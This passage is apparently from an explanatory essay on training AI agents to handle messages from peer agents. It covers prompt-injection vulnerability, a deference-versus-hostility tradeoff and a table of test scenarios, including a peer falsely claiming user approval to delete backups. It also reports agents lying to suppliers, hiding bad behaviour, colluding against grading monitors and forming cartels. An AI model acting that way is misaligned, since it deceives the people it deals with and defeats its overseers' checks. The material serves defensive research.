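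Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, though Anthropic's other safeguards closed the gap in practice. A review of the system card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, suggests that removing the training was the likely reason. If so, the training had been partly effective, and removing it made the model more honest but less able to protect itself.

Either half of the training could have caused the dishonesty. A model rewarded for profit could learn to lie to suppliers without ever meeting a hostile agent. It could also learn from repeated scams that everyone lies in business. Comparing four versions of a model would separate these explanations: one with both kinds of training, one with only the business training, one with only the training against hostile agents, and one with neither. If only the business training produced lying, developers could keep the training against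 hostile agents.

### Why less trust is not enough

Making agents more suspicious to counter deference worsens hostility, and making them more trusting to counter hostility worsens deference. Anthropic noted a similar tradeoff with liars and hidden facts. Suppose an agent receives 90 legitimate requests and 10 malicious ones from its peers, and accepts 90 percent of each. It does 81 useful things and 9 harmful ones. If training makes it accept only half of each kind, it does 45 useful things and 5 harmful ones. An agent that checked whether each request fitted its task and came from someone entitled to make it might still accept 81 of the legitimate requests but only one of the malicious ones.

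People rely partly on institutions to decide whom to trust, because they can't always judge honesty directly. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness, and that the risk to their reputations discourages people from lying. An agent usually has no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers it. Training can teach an agent to check a sender's authority, but the system around the agent must provide something to check against, such as a reliable record of who assigned each task.

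Deference and hostility can also occur together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so a reward for getting along with other agents could encourage both. Anderson warns that agents sharing a single score may develop terse messages that people can't follow, and that agents rewarded for their own contributions may claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it.

### What the data would need to contain

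Training data for agent-to-agent settings would have to vary the sender, the sender's authority and the harm in the request independently. A model could learn to refuse all peers if every peer message in the training set were an attack, or to obey them all if every message came from a helpful teammate. The table gives some examples for an agent whose user has asked it to keep a build folder tidy.

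| What the agent reads | Good response |
|---|---|
| Its orchestrator tells it to delete last week's temporary files | Check the files and delete them |
| A peer asks for the same thing | Do the same, since it is part of the job |
| Its orchestrator tells it to delete another customer's backups | Refuse and tell the user |
| A peer says the user has approved deleting the backups | Ask the user or the orchestrator |
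| Several peers delete backups without asking the agent to do anything | Leave the backups alone and report the deletions |
| A peer warns that the folder contains the only copy of a file | Stop and check |

Injection training is least likely to cover the case where peers delete backups, because that case contains no instruction for the model to resist. The warning about the file is meant to keep the model from learning to ignore everyone without authority. Each case would also need versions in which people have the same role and use the same wording, so that the model doesn't learn to treat "AI" as a sign of danger or safety.

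The examples should also vary in wording and length. In Mou and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded between 1 and 59 percent of the time, depending on which of six ways the attacker presented the instruction. Attacks worked better when the agent encountered them early in a task and near the end of the text it was reading. Tasks in their dataset average 14.9 steps, compared with only 2.7 and 1.9 in the two earlier training datasets they examined. Agents spent days on OpenAI's message board, far longer than a 15-step task, so training would need at least some examples with long histories and peers that change their behavior partway through.

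A model rewarded only for finishing tasks has a reason to accept any peer's help with an impossible one. Training should therefore include some impossible tasks and give full reward for turning to an available person or reporting tool. The scoring would also have to count harm to people outside the group, or it would treat a profitable cartel as successful teamwork.

Anderson argues that using another model to penalize bad behavior may teach agents to hide it, or even to collude against the model that grades them, as long as the behavior still helps them earn a high reward. Developers could reduce this risk by removing the reward for the behavior and by keeping some monitors out of training so that agents don't learn to satisfy them.

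To show that such data is worth the effort, developers would have to compare it with the same amount of ordinary safety training. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' chats about ethical dilemmas also improved behavior in tool use, so similar chats might improve behavior among agents too. The comparison should test both versions of the model in roles, group sizes and message channels that were absent from their training. It should also measure how often each version refuses legitimate requests from its peers, because an agent that refused every request would score very well on a test of harmful requests alone.
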